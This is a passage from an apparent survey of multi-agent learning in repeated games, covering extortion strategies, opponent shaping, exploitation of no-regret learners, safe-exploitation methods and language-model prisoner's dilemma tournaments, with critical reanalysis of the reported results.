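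Ordinary agents were first trained by reinforcement learning with 80 different partners, and the whole process was recorded. Algorithm Distillation (AD) trains a model to predict the next move in these records, which run from an agent's first weak games to its best ones. If the model learns to reproduce that improvement, it should get better during play as the recorded agents did. Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) instead trains a model to predict the move the fully trained agent would have made. Both are therefore forms of behaviour cloning with a long history as input.

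The 80 training partners all learned from rewards. The test partners were hand-written programs from four families. These programs typically chose a different move from the training partners in more than half of all situations.

| Test | AD | DPT | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| New partners, six familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| – the kitchen with the worst results | −7.9 | −15.9 | 0.0 |
| – the other five kitchens | 11.3 | 12.0 | 8.9 |
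| New partners, two new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 8.0 |

With new partners in familiar kitchens, the models averaged less than random play in only one of six kitchens, a weaker result than the paper's abstract suggests. The paper's text gives overall averages of 12.4 for DPT, 9.1 for AD and 5.5 for random play, but these numbers are mislabeled scores for individual kitchens in its results table. When the kitchens were also new, both models averaged less than random play, although DPT scored slightly above it in one of the two kitchens.

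Partners earned much of random play's score. The most capable family of partners could cook alone, and with them random play averaged between 35 and 40 points in four of the familiar kitchens, where both models scored 40. In the kitchen with the worst results, random play scored zero, presumably because it never delivered anything. The models had learned to deliver dishes there, but not to deliver the right ones with the least capable partners, with whom AD averaged −18.0 and DPT −23.4.

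Neither model improved noticeably between the first 20 and the last 20 of its 100 games with a partner. Showing AD its partner's moves raised its mean score in familiar kitchens from 8.1 to 9.0, but lowered it from 2.6 to −0.5 in new ones. Histories of up to 10,000 steps did not solve the problem either.

The failure isn't specific to cloning. Jing and colleagues trained a third model on the same records to maximise reward, and it averaged 8.3 in familiar kitchens and 3.4 in new ones. AD and DPT did moderately better in familiar kitchens when the new test partners had learned by reward, like those in training. Unfamiliar kinds of partner therefore explain part of the low scores, but AD and DPT hardly adapted even with this milder change.

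### Adapting to poker opponents

If a version of poker is small enough, a computer can calculate an equilibrium strategy, which is a stronger baseline than random play. No opponent can beat this strategy in the long run if the players alternate positions. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) compares an adaptive agent with such a strategy in Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two rounds of betting.

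StratFormer keeps running counts of how often its opponent folds, calls and raises in different circumstances. In the first phase of training, it learned to predict opponents' moves while the equilibrium strategy played the hands. In the second phase, it learned to exploit them. Its target for each opponent mixed the best response with the equilibrium strategy, giving the latter a weight of

0.35 × max(0, 1 − ε/0.40)

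where ε is the opponent's exploitability in big blinds a hand, a big blind being poker's usual unit for stakes. Opponents with ε of at least 0.40 therefore called for a pure best response, while the agent was to stay closer to equilibrium against stronger ones.

Caen and colleagues made 50 training opponents by biasing the equilibrium strategy towards particular habits. They made 12 test opponents in the same way with new random numbers, so the test opponents were new but of the same kind as those in training. StratFormer and the equilibrium strategy then each played them with identical deals. The next table gives the baseline gaps in big blinds a hand.

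| Opponent | Mild version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Over-caller (calls too much, hardly folds) | −0.171 | +0.013 |
| Passive (hardly raises) | −0.058 | +0.139 |
| Nit (folds too much) | −0.021 | +0.084 |
| Loose-aggressive (plays many hands, raises often) | −0.020 | +0.193 |
| Tight-passive (plays few hands, rarely raises) | +0.071 | +0.046 |
| Maniac (raises far too much) | +0.173 | +0.821 |

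StratFormer gained 0.106 on average, but almost two thirds of the total came from playing the strong maniac. Without that opponent, the mean gain is 0.041. Against the mild versions, StratFormer earned slightly less on average than the equilibrium strategy. Against the equilibrium strategy itself, it did 0.050 worse than another copy of that strategy would have.

Caen and colleagues suspect that StratFormer bluffed too often against the mild over-caller. A bluff wins only if the opponent folds, so these losses would be a failure to exploit the opponent. StratFormer had trained with opponents of this general type, and predicting their moves better would not have helped unless it also chose the right reply.

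Seven gains and two losses are statistically clear by the intervals that Caen and colleagues give, although they count six gains in their text. Those intervals are too narrow because each is based on only three trials. With the usual correction for so few trials, five gains remain clear, as does the loss against the mild over-caller.

Staying close to equilibrium limited the agent's losses against the equilibrium strategy. A version that trained towards the best response from the start, with no pull towards equilibrium, had a similar average gain of 0.102 in a shorter test, but it lost 0.101 a hand against the equilibrium strategy, about twice as much.

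### What wider and worst-case pools cost

Training with a wider pool of partners reduces an agent's dependence on any one of them. In laser tag, Lanctot and colleagues trained new agents against mixtures of policies from several levels of training, where each level had learned to respond to those below it. The loss with partners from other training runs fell from 34.2 to 5.5 per cent.

In the three-round prisoner's dilemma, adding the nine partners to training raised the mean score with held-out partners from 6.49 (self-play) to 8.07 (population best response). Minimax regret scored 0.31 points lower than population best response in the original scenarios and 0.11 points lower with the held-out partners, but its largest regret with those partners was 4.35, compared with 5.63 for population best response.

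Maximin utility gave up more, 0.85 points in the original scenarios, yet it had the highest held-out mean, which it achieved by defecting most of the time. Its lowest score of 3 and largest regret of 9 are the same as those of always defect, and its held-out mean of 8.34 is within the range estimated for that rule. During training, the method weighted the always-defecting partner so heavily that the agent hardly met cooperative ones. Villin and colleagues note that the agent had not learned how to respond when a partner cooperated.

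The agent's lead in the held-out test may also come more from the mix of scenarios than from skill with unfamiliar players. Its match with its own copy, which earned it only 3 points, was one of ten original scenarios but apparently one of 513 in the test. Without that match, its original mean would be 8.21 instead of 7.69, which accounts for most of the rise to 8.34 in the test. Giving the match less weight lowers the mean of an agent that cooperates with its copy.

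In the kitchens, worst-case training did not appear to lower the average score with training partners. The maximin agent averaged 266.9 with them, compared with 209.7 for population best response, even though population best response was trained to maximise exactly that average. It must therefore have stopped well short of the best policy for its own pool. Villin and colleagues suggest that shifting the weight towards difficult partners acted as a curriculum and sped up learning. If so, part of the maximin agent's 44-point lead with held-out partners came from learning the game better, and only the rest from being prepared for difficult partners.

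## Opponents trained or designed to exploit a learner

Most opponents so far have followed habits that a learner could discover. An opponent can also be trained or designed to exploit how the learner adapts. The learner changes its play to raise its score, and the opponent's moves help determine that score, so the opponent can steer the learner's play. The learner can then score far below its opponent, but not necessarily below what tit-for-tat would have scored.

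### Fixed rules that lead a learner

*Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2001) tested two fixed rules designed for opponents that learn a best response. Bully finds the move that earns it the most when the opponent makes its best reply, and plays that move every round. Godfather picks a pair of moves that gives each player more than that player could guarantee alone. It plays its half of the pair as long as the opponent plays the other half, and answers any departure with the move that holds the opponent to the payoff it could guarantee alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, Bully always defects and Godfather is tit-for-tat.

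Both rules played two Q-learners, one with no memory and one that remembered only its own last move. The learners also played each other and copies of themselves. Each match had 30,000 rounds, the learners explored at random in a tenth of them, and the scores come from the last 5,000. In chicken, the other game in the table, players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3.5 and the cooperator gets 1.5. The entries are points per round for the strategy on the left.

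| Strategy | Prisoner's dilemma, opponent without memory | Prisoner's dilemma, opponent with memory | Chicken, opponent without memory | Chicken, opponent with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner without memory | 1.18 | 1.17 | 2.45 | 2.39 |
| Q-learner with memory | 1.16 | 1.20 | 2.54 | 2.87 |
| Bully | 1.20 | 1.20 | 3.38 | 3.37 |
| Godfather | 1.38 | 2.95 | 2.85 | 2.95 |

Against a Q-learner with memory, another Q-learner of the same kind scores 1.74 points a round less than tit-for-tat does. Tit-for-tat rewards cooperation in the next round, so a learner that remembers its last move can detect the connection. Another learner doesn't respond as consistently. The Q-learner facing tit-for-tat gains about as much as tit-for-tat does, because their totals can't differ by more than 5 points, so a learner can benefit when its opponent steers its behavior.

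In chicken, Bully defects every round. The best reply is to cooperate, which gets 1.5 points a round, while always defecting would get only 1. The learners settle on cooperating, and Bully scores more than twice as much as they do, even though no strategy could average more than 1.5 against it.

A leader that reacts to its opponent can also impose an unfair deal in the prisoner's dilemma. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (2022) studies a leader that announces its strategy for the whole match and a follower that plays the best response. If the leader rewards steady cooperation, the follower cooperates until the last round, and the leader earns 3(T − 1) points in T rounds. If the leader instead defects in every odd round, cooperates in every even one, and threatens permanent defection if the follower ever defects, the follower's best response is still to cooperate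 until the last round. Over 200 rounds, the follower then earns 302 points and the leader 797. Tit-for-tat would defect in round 2 in response to the leader's first defection, trigger permanent defection, and finish with 202 points.

### How extortion works

Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that a player can impose an unfair split without announcing anything. Mutual defection pays 1 point a round, so call anything above 1 a surplus. An extorter makes its own average surplus a fixed multiple χ of its opponent's:

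s(X) − 1 = χ × [s(Y) − 1]

Here s(X) and s(Y) are the average scores of the extorter and the opponent over a long match. The equation holds however the opponent plays, and the extorter needs to remember only the previous round. The next table shows how to build a strategy for χ = 3. Each pair lists the extorter's move first.

| Previous round | C, C | C, D | D, C | D, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extorter's surplus minus 3 times the opponent's | 2 − 6 = −4 | −1 − 12 = −13 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 |
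| Probability that the extorter cooperates next | 22/26 | 13/26 | 7/26 | 0 |

Each entry in the last row is 1 if the extorter has just cooperated or 0 if it has just defected, plus 1/26 of the number above it. The added amount is the expected change in the extorter's cooperation from one round to the next. Over a long match these changes must average zero, because a cooperation rate can't keep rising or falling forever. Each change is 1/26 of the difference between the extorter's surplus and three times the opponent's, so that difference must also average zero, whatever strategy the opponent uses. This gives the equation above.

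The opponent can now raise its own score only by raising the extorter's three times as much. It does best by cooperating in every round. The extorter then switches from cooperation to defection with probability 4/26 and back with probability 7/26, so it cooperates in 7/11 of rounds. The opponent averages about 1.91 points per round (3 × 7/11), and the extorter averages about 3.73 (3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11).

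### Why the victim can outscore tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat forces the two averages to be equal in a long match. If one surplus is three times the other and the two are also equal, both must be zero, so tit-for-tat and the extorter each average only 1 point a round. In a 200-round match where the extorter opens with cooperation, the expected totals are:

| Strategy | Its points | Extorter's points |
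|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 384 | 744 |
| Tit-for-tat | 216 | 221 |
| Always defect | 208 | 198 |

An agent that learns to cooperate fully with the extorter finishes about 360 points behind it, a large exploitation loss (points lost because an opponent takes advantage of how the agent behaves). Yet the agent's baseline gap to tit-for-tat is about +169, meaning it scores that many more points against the extorter than tit-for-tat does. A tester who looked only at each player's margin against the extorter would call the agent a failure and tit-for-tat a success, although tit-for-tat earned little more than half as much as the agent.

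Press and Dyson conclude that a player who simply evolves towards higher scores does best by giving in to extortion. Refusing can make sense if the extorter is also learning. *Outlearning extortioners* studies "unbending" strategies, which can push an adapting extorter towards fairness. Such a strategy gives up points now for a chance of scoring more later, and it gains nothing if the extorter never changes.

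Extortion also scores poorly when the opponent doesn't give in and cooperate. It earns about 221 points against tit-for-tat, where cooperation would have earned 600, and two extorters average 1 point a round with each other. This fits the poor results of such strategies in the large tournaments, where most opponents were fixed rules that never learned to give in.

People learn to give in to extortion, at least under some conditions. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against extortionate or generous programs. When the matches were long enough and the participants knew that they faced a computer, the extortionate programs scored more than the generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given. Once people had learned, they cooperated about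 equally often with both kinds of program.

### What a player can enforce

Extortion belongs to a wider family of zero-determinant strategies. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, write one part of this family as

κ − s(X) = χ × [κ − s(Y)]

where κ lies between 1 and 3 for the usual payoffs. With κ = 1 this is the extortion equation. With κ = 3 the strategy is generous, because it accepts χ times as large a shortfall from mutual cooperation as its opponent does. Tit-for-tat, which keeps the averages equal, would earn 3 points a round from a generous strategy and 1 from an extortionate one, for any χ above 1.

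Dimou and McAvoy proved that longer memory gives no extra power to enforce such relations. If any strategy can enforce one on average, so can a strategy that uses only the opponent's last move and its own previous probability of cooperating. Their result covers matches that may end after any round, but the chance of another round must be high enough, and they give a formula for the minimum. In such matches tit-for-tat can't enforce exactly equal expected scores, since a defection in the last round goes unanswered.

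An exploiter can still benefit from a longer memory. Dimou and McAvoy consider relations that hold against every opponent, whereas an exploiter only needs to succeed against its target. If it knows how that target learns, it can use strategies that would fail against any other opponent.

### Sequence models that learn to extort each other

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied targets that adapt within a match. The agents are small recurrent networks that process the whole match so far. In each of the 100 rounds, both players score 1 if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 2 and the cooperator loses 1.

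They used two training methods. Predictive policy improvement trains a network to predict moves and rewards, simulates 15 rounds ahead before each move, and shifts its play towards moves that do well in the simulation. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard method that makes moves more likely when they lead to higher scores than expected. The experiment then took the process apart:

1. An agent trained only against random opponents, each with a memory of one round. Five numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1 set such an opponent's chance of cooperating at the start and after each possible outcome. No label identified the opponent. The agent learned to work out whom it was facing and move to the best response during the match.
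2. Weis and colleagues froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, drawing out cooperation and keeping the larger share of the points.
3. Two agents that had learned extortion then trained against each other. Each one's pressure made the other more cooperative within a match, and further training reinforced the change.
4. In the full experiment, learners trained from the start in a mixed pool, playing half their matches against each other and half against random one-round opponents. They ended up cooperating with each other.

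The second step shows a drawback of adaptability. The frozen agent had learned to cooperate when an opponent's responses made cooperation score higher, and none of its training opponents had chosen their responses to exploit it. With predictive policy improvement, the exploiter averaged about 0.9 points a round, less than the 1 point each player gets from mutual cooperation, so it took a larger share of a smaller total. The A2C exploiter averaged about 1.25 against an A2C target. With these payoffs, the target could then average at most about 0.5.

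Tit-for-tat did not play these exploiters, so the gap between its score and the frozen agents' scores is unknown. Against a true extorter, tit-for-tat would end up near zero on this payoff scale, and a victim with even a small positive score would outscore it. The A2C exploiter plays irregularly, so how tit-for-tat would compare with that exploiter's victim is harder to predict. Weis and colleagues suspect that the exploiter found a complex attack suited to its particular target.

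They also tested which conditions cooperation needed. When they removed the random opponents, the learners ended in mutual defection. The learners also did so when the pool stayed mixed but each agent was told whom it was facing, including the exact probabilities of the random opponents. An agent with that information did not need to learn to adapt during a match, so the others could not extort it. Both results held on average over ten runs for both methods.

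The third step was less reliable with A2C, where pairs of extorters first moved towards cooperation but sometimes fell back into defection. The paper's evidence for cooperation also comes from learners that trained together, so it doesn't show that they would do well against the catalogue strategies, many of which remember more than one round.

### Shaping how an opponent learns

The exploiters in that study influenced an opponent whose parameters were fixed, whereas opponent shaping targets one that is still learning. A method Foerster and colleagues tested in 2017 calculates how the agent's policy will affect the opponent's next learning step. Later methods train the agent over many matches, so it learns from experience how its play changes the opponent.

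Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a network to produce the update rule itself. After each match, their agent, DUOS, uses both players' moves and its own rewards to update its policy for the next match. It has no access to the opponent's policy or learning rule. In the test, each pairing played 50 matches of 20 rounds with the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs.

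One opponent was a naive learner, which treats DUOS's policy from the last match as fixed and adjusts its own policy a step towards a higher score against it. At first, both players cooperated in about half of the rounds. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent and DUOS in 16.4 per cent. Over all 50 matches, DUOS averaged 3.96 points a round and the naive learner 0.90.

Against any opponent, tit-for-tat earns at least 19 points in a 20-round match, or 0.95 a round, and always defect earns at least 1 point a round. The naive learner scored below both minimums, so it would have done better with either rule, unlike the victims of plain extortion.

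The difference seems to come from timing. An extorter with a fixed strategy has to make cooperation worthwhile, or a learner will stop cooperating. DUOS can keep changing its policy, so the naive learner is always responding to an outdated one. Lee and colleagues tested this by replaying the matches with DUOS frozen at the policy it had after the first match. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14.1 per cent of rounds.

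Other shapers scored less against the same learner or left it with a higher score. Against M-FOS, which trains a policy to choose the agent's next policy, the naive learner averaged 1.08 points while M-FOS averaged 3.88. Against SHAPER, a recurrent agent that acts on its own history, the learner averaged 1.57. Tit-for-tat's guaranteed minimum doesn't show whether it would have scored more than the naive learner did in those matches, and the tournament included no fixed strategies.

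Shapers that mainly learn to exploit can do badly against each other. When M-FOS played a version of itself that relies on match history, the two averaged about 1.05 points a round, close to the score for mutual defection. DUOS averaged 2.93 against copies and separately trained versions of itself. In its initial training, it played copies of itself 40 per cent of the time, naive learners 40 per cent of the time, and players that almost always cooperated or almost always defected the other 20 per cent. As in the work of Weis and colleagues, agents that practised with both exploitable learners and agents like themselves learned to treat the two differently.

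DUOS had the highest average in the tournament, 2.18, although it finished behind its opponent in six of its eight pairings. Its average came partly from a large gain against the naive learner and partly from cooperating with opponents that took slightly more than half of the payoff.

### Learners with no regret

A learner can also be exploited despite a mathematical guarantee of low average regret, which means that no single move played throughout would have earned it much more. This guarantee protected the regret-minimising agents from large losses in rock-paper-scissors, but it protects a learner less in games where one player's gain isn't the other's loss.

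Economists call the player who commits first a Stackelberg leader. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) defines the Stackelberg value as the most a leader can earn by fixing its move, or its probabilities for each move, when the other player best-responds. Under mild conditions, an exploiter can earn this value on average against a low-regret learner by playing the leader's best fixed strategy every round.

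The exploiter can sometimes do better by changing its play. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019), Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved this for mean-based learners, which nearly always choose the move with the best record so far. The game below works like the one in their proof. The exploiter chooses the row, and its points are listed first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
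| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The exploiter does best when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the exploiter loses 2 points whenever it plays Bottom against Middle. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, its average score is not positive against any column. The Stackelberg value is therefore zero.

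Now suppose the exploiter plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500. The learner plays Left in the first half. At the halfway point, Left would have earned 5 points, Right 0 and Middle −500. After the switch to Bottom, Left loses its lead within five rounds, but Middle needs the remaining 495 to make up its deficit. The learner plays Right in those rounds, and the exploiter collects about 990 points.

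The learner ends with a total of about zero. No single column would have earned it more over the 1,000 rounds, so it has no regret in the usual sense. Yet it would have gained 495 points by playing Middle whenever it played Right. Swap regret measures how much a learner would have gained by replacing one move with another wherever it occurs. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) reports that Deng, Schneider and Sivan also proved that a learner with low swap regret holds the exploiter to the Stackelberg value, apart from an amount that becomes negligible per round. The paper also mentions a result by Braverman and colleagues that a seller facing a mean-based buyer can take almost the whole benefit of their trade.

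*Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) examines whether an exploiter can find its best plan efficiently. A leader's best one-shot commitment is easy to compute, but finding the best sequence of moves against a mean-based learner is a control problem, because every move changes the learner's record. In *Strategizing against Q-learners*, Arslantas, Yuceel and Sayin (2024) similarly model an exploiter that knows a Q-learner's algorithm and treats the learner's current estimates as the state of a larger game. Since those estimates can take any value, the method rounds them to a grid before planning.

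An exploiter can do worse when it faces several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two low-regret learners in which the exploiter earns less than its Stackelberg value, meaning the most it could earn by committing to a strategy if the learners then played a Nash equilibrium. The exploiter can guarantee only a lower value, which is defined the same way except that the learners' moves may be correlated.

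In the prisoner's dilemma, ordinary regret creates a different problem, because a learner can keep it low only by defecting in nearly every round. The regret calculation holds the opponent's moves fixed, so each round of cooperation adds at least 1 point of regret against always defect. Defecting this often prevents extortion but also rules out sustained cooperation. In a long match against tit-for-tat, the learner would average close to 1 point a round, while another tit-for-tat player would average 3. Low swap regret doesn't help, because it requires at least as much defection.

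Policy regret avoids this mistake. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (Lyu and Xu, 2026) describes it as comparing the learner's earnings with what a fixed strategy would have earned if the opponent had responded to that strategy. The baseline gap uses the same comparison.

### Limiting the loss

A designer may want an agent to exploit weak opponents without becoming an easy target. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling addressed this problem for poker in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007). In their experiments, a counter-strategy calculated to beat a particular program did well against it but could lose heavily to others. Their compromise, the restricted Nash response, is the agent's equilibrium strategy in a modified game where the opponent follows a given model with probability p and otherwise plays whatever hurts the agent most.

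Suppose a model of a rock-paper-scissors opponent says that it plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. For a match of 1,000 rounds, the restricted Nash responses are:

| Trust in the model, p | Agent's play | Average gain if the model is right | Largest average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/3 | Each move one third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 2/3 and 8/9 | Paper two thirds, rock one third | 167 | 333 |
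| Above 8/9 | Always paper | 250 | 1,000 |

The middle policy gets two thirds of the possible gain and risks one third of the possible loss. A restricted Nash response earns at least as much against the opponent model as any other strategy with the same worst case. But if the model is wrong, the agent can still lose up to 333 points in a match where random play would average zero.

Using a single value of p also assumes that every part of the model is equally reliable. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (2009), Johanson and Bowling instead made trust in the model depend on how many observations it has of each situation. The agent plays close to a best response where it has seen the opponent often, and assumes a worst-case opponent where it has no data. It exploits less at first, and the method still assumes that the opponent will keep playing as it did in the data.

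Ganzfried and Sandholm's safe exploitation has a stronger guarantee. As Lyu and Xu summarise it, the agent exploits mistakes while earning at least the equilibrium payoff on average. It risks only the points that an opponent's mistakes have already given it. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move that loses to the other three, an agent that chooses evenly among the three normal moves gains 30 points if its opponent plays the fourth move 30 times. It can then play only paper for 30 rounds without risk of finishing below zero on average.

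This guarantee prevents a strictly safe agent from exploiting some weaknesses. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, random play averages zero even against an opponent that always chooses rock. The agent therefore never gains an expected profit that it could risk, and has to keep playing at random. It can't risk winnings from a lucky run, because the guarantee applies to its average score.

Strict safety would lower scores even more in the prisoner's dilemma, because it requires defecting in the first round. Against grim trigger, an agent that did this would score at least 396 points less than the 600 that tit-for-tat earns in 200 rounds.

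Training against exploiters is a less formal defence. Lee and colleagues repeatedly trained an opponent to score as highly as possible against DUOS, added it to the pool and resumed DUOS's training. After six cycles, DUOS's exploitability in matching pennies, a two-move game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, fell from 0.376 to 0.144 points a round. Its mean score in the prisoner's dilemma tournament rose by 0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.15 to +0.19, so the added protection did not clearly lower its score there. The method does not guarantee protection against an exploiter that the training failed to find.

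An agent that keeps learning can also repair a weakness while an exploiter is still testing it. Lyu and Xu examine an exploiter that tries a strategy in practice games and then decides whether to rely on it in the next game. Its opponent sees the practice games too. If the exploiter decides when to stop practicing based only on the results, the opponent can predict when it will stop and change its play just before the game that counts. The exploiter therefore has to make its stopping time partly random.

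That protection makes exploitation slower. Suppose an exploiter wants a strategy that wins at least 60 per cent of the time, has one that starts at 70 per cent, and accepts a 5 per cent chance of choosing a strategy that has fallen below 60 per cent. Ignoring constant factors, Lyu and Xu's formula gives about 480 practice games, compared with about 72 if the exploiter knew that its opponent never adapted. The weakness has to last through all of those games, so the opponent can reduce the strategy's chance of winning by no more than about 0.0002 a game.

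## Language models against fixed strategies

A language model can play a repeated game without being trained on it. An experimenter puts the rules, the payoffs and the moves so far into a prompt, and the model replies with its next move. Its policy depends on both its general training and the prompt, so changing either can change how it plays.

No one can list all the opponents a language model encountered in training. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger have been in print for decades, and the Axelrod library's code is public, so the training text probably describes many of the strategies the model later plays against. A good score against them may come from remembering published advice, so it doesn't show that the model can handle an unfamiliar opponent.

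### A tournament with 240 strategies

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) ran the largest test, in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*. They had language models play against 240 classical strategies with the usual payoffs, and repeated each pairing 20 times. Matches lasted either 50 rounds, a length both players knew, or an average of 20 rounds, with a 5 per cent chance of ending after each one. Their prompt names the game, lists the payoffs and asks for a move. They tried several versions and chose the one that gave the most consistent play.

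Singh and colleagues conclude that the models did as well as the best classical strategies, and sometimes better. They describe the models as nice, provocable and generous, meaning that they open with cooperation, retaliate against defection and sometimes forgive it.

The evidence for that ranking is thin. The paper's text doesn't name the models, and it gives neither a table of scores nor tit-for-tat's rank. It reports that the models' wins and their lead over their opponents grew steadily during matches. But a strategy that always defects wins most of its matches without scoring well, so a model could lead its opponents and still earn far fewer points than tit-for-tat.

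Some of the other numbers look wrong. In a comparison with ten human players, the best model cooperated in 81.4 per cent of its moves against fixed strategies and averaged a payoff of 4.25. That payoff is impossible if it means points per round, because a player scores at most 3 when cooperating and 5 when defecting, and so could average at most 3.37 at that cooperation rate. The paper also contradicts itself on whether models or people adapted faster when an opponent changed strategy. Until someone publishes the scores, the claim that language models match the best of the 240 strategies is unconfirmed.

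### Cooperative models in a hostile population

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used only ten fixed strategies, but they name their models and publish much more detail. They started most of their tournaments with 24 players, two copies each of the ten strategies, an OpenAI model and a Google Gemini model. Everyone played everyone else, and strategies that scored well then gained copies at the expense of the others. They repeated this until they had run five phases. A strategy with N copies would have

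N × (F / F̄)²

copies in the next phase, where F is its average score per move and F̄ is the average of all the strategies' scores. The program then rounded these numbers and adjusted the total back to 24.

The prompt contained the payoffs, the match history, the chance that the match would end after each round, and an instruction for the model to maximise its total score. The table shows how many copies were left in the last phase.

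| Models | Chance of ending | OpenAI model | Gemini model | Tit-for-tat | Most copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10% | 2 | 2 | 2 | Win-stay lose-shift, 6 |
| The same | 25% | 2 | 2 | 3 | Tit-for-tat, 3 |
| GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 3 | 2 | 2 | Bayesian, 7 |
| The same | 25% | 2 | 2 | 2 | All equal |
| The same | 75% | 0 | 16 | 0 | Gemini, 16 |

The Bayesian strategy estimates which of four simple rules its opponent is using and plays the best response to the likeliest one.

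Survival is a coarse measure, because a strategy with two copies keeps two if its score is anywhere from about 13 per cent below the average to 12 per cent above it. When a model and tit-for-tat both end with two copies, either could have scored noticeably more than the other. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each tournament only once, with matches of random length, so a difference of one copy means little.

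The result is much clearer in the run where matches had a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round. These matches lasted about 1.3 rounds on average, too short for retaliation to make cooperation worthwhile. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 2.2 per cent of its moves and took over most of the population. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 95.7 per cent of its moves and was eliminated by the third phase.

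Payne and Alloui-Cros rightly call this a catastrophic failure to adapt, but tit-for-tat disappeared in the same phase. It too opens by cooperating, and most matches ended before it could retaliate. So GPT-4o mini did badly, but not clearly worse than tit-for-tat. The only fixed strategy that survived was suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens by defecting.

In longer matches, neither newer model played quite like tit-for-tat. The next table shows how likely each was to cooperate, given the outcome of the previous round, in matches that had a 10 per cent chance of ending after every round.

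| Last round (own move, opponent's move) | C, C | C, D | D, C | D, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.992 | 0.155 | 0.333 | 0.089 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.992 | 0.034 | 0.202 | 0.083 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both models are closer to grim trigger than to tit-for-tat. After defecting against a cooperator, they usually defected again, whereas tit-for-tat would have cooperated. These results are averages over all opponents, so a model may have treated some opponents quite differently.

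Gemini 2.5 Flash seems to have lost points by defecting against grim trigger, which never defects first. It cooperated in only 70 per cent of their rounds and averaged 21.9 points a match. It would have averaged about 28.7 by always cooperating. They played only 20 matches, so luck with match lengths may explain part of the gap, but defecting first against grim trigger is a clear case of failed exploitation.

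Another tournament started with four copies each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, the Bayesian strategy and random play. Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving, cooperating 63 per cent of the time after an opponent defected, compared with 47 per cent for GPT-4o mini. But it finished with five copies, while GPT-4o mini had three and Gemini and the Bayesian strategy had six each. A forgiving model can do reasonably well when most of the others tend to cooperate.

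### Are the models remembering the literature?

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorised knowledge would be of limited use in their tournaments because the matches ended at random, one opponent moved at random, and there was little published research on matches between language models. They also asked the models to explain each move. In a sample of about 3,200 explanations, about 94 per cent of Gemini's and about 76 per cent of the OpenAI models' mentioned how long the match might last.

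This is a good argument that the models were not replaying matches from their training text. But a model can do well by following general advice that is easy to find in the literature, such as to cooperate first, retaliate, and defect when the end is near. Some explanations included a guess that the opponent was playing tit-for-tat. A model that recognises a published strategy and recalls the best reply is using memory, even if it has never seen that particular match.

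In one case, GPT-4o mini cooperated even though its explanation mentioned the 75 per cent chance that the match would end. The reason given was that cooperating could build trust if the game continued. This is sensible advice for a long match, but it looks misapplied here. A stronger test of memorisation would use opponents written after the model's training ended, with unfamiliar payoffs and no mention of the prisoner's dilemma.

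### Opponents that never retaliate

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues told the models that each match would last ten rounds, but didn't name the game and labeled the two moves with arbitrary letters. The paper was submitted in December 2023 and published in 2025, so its models are old. Mutual cooperation earned each player 8 points, and mutual defection earned each 5. If only one player defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 0.

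Akata and colleagues included three fixed opponents: one that always defects, one that always cooperates, and one that defects once and then always cooperates. They didn't test tit-for-tat or random play against these opponents, but we can work out what each would have scored because the opponents are so simple.

| Player | Against always defect | Against always cooperate | Against defect once | Mean |
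|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 50 | 100 | 95 | 81.7 |
| Claude 2 | 40 | 98 | 88 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4 | 45 | 80 | 90 | 71.7 |
| Tit-for-tat (calculated) | 45 | 80 | 74 | 66.3 |
| Random play (calculated) | 25 | 90 | 83.5 | 66.2 |
| text-davinci-003 | 20 | 98 | 74 | 64.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0 | 80 | 72 | 50.7 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0 | 80 | 72 | 50.7 |

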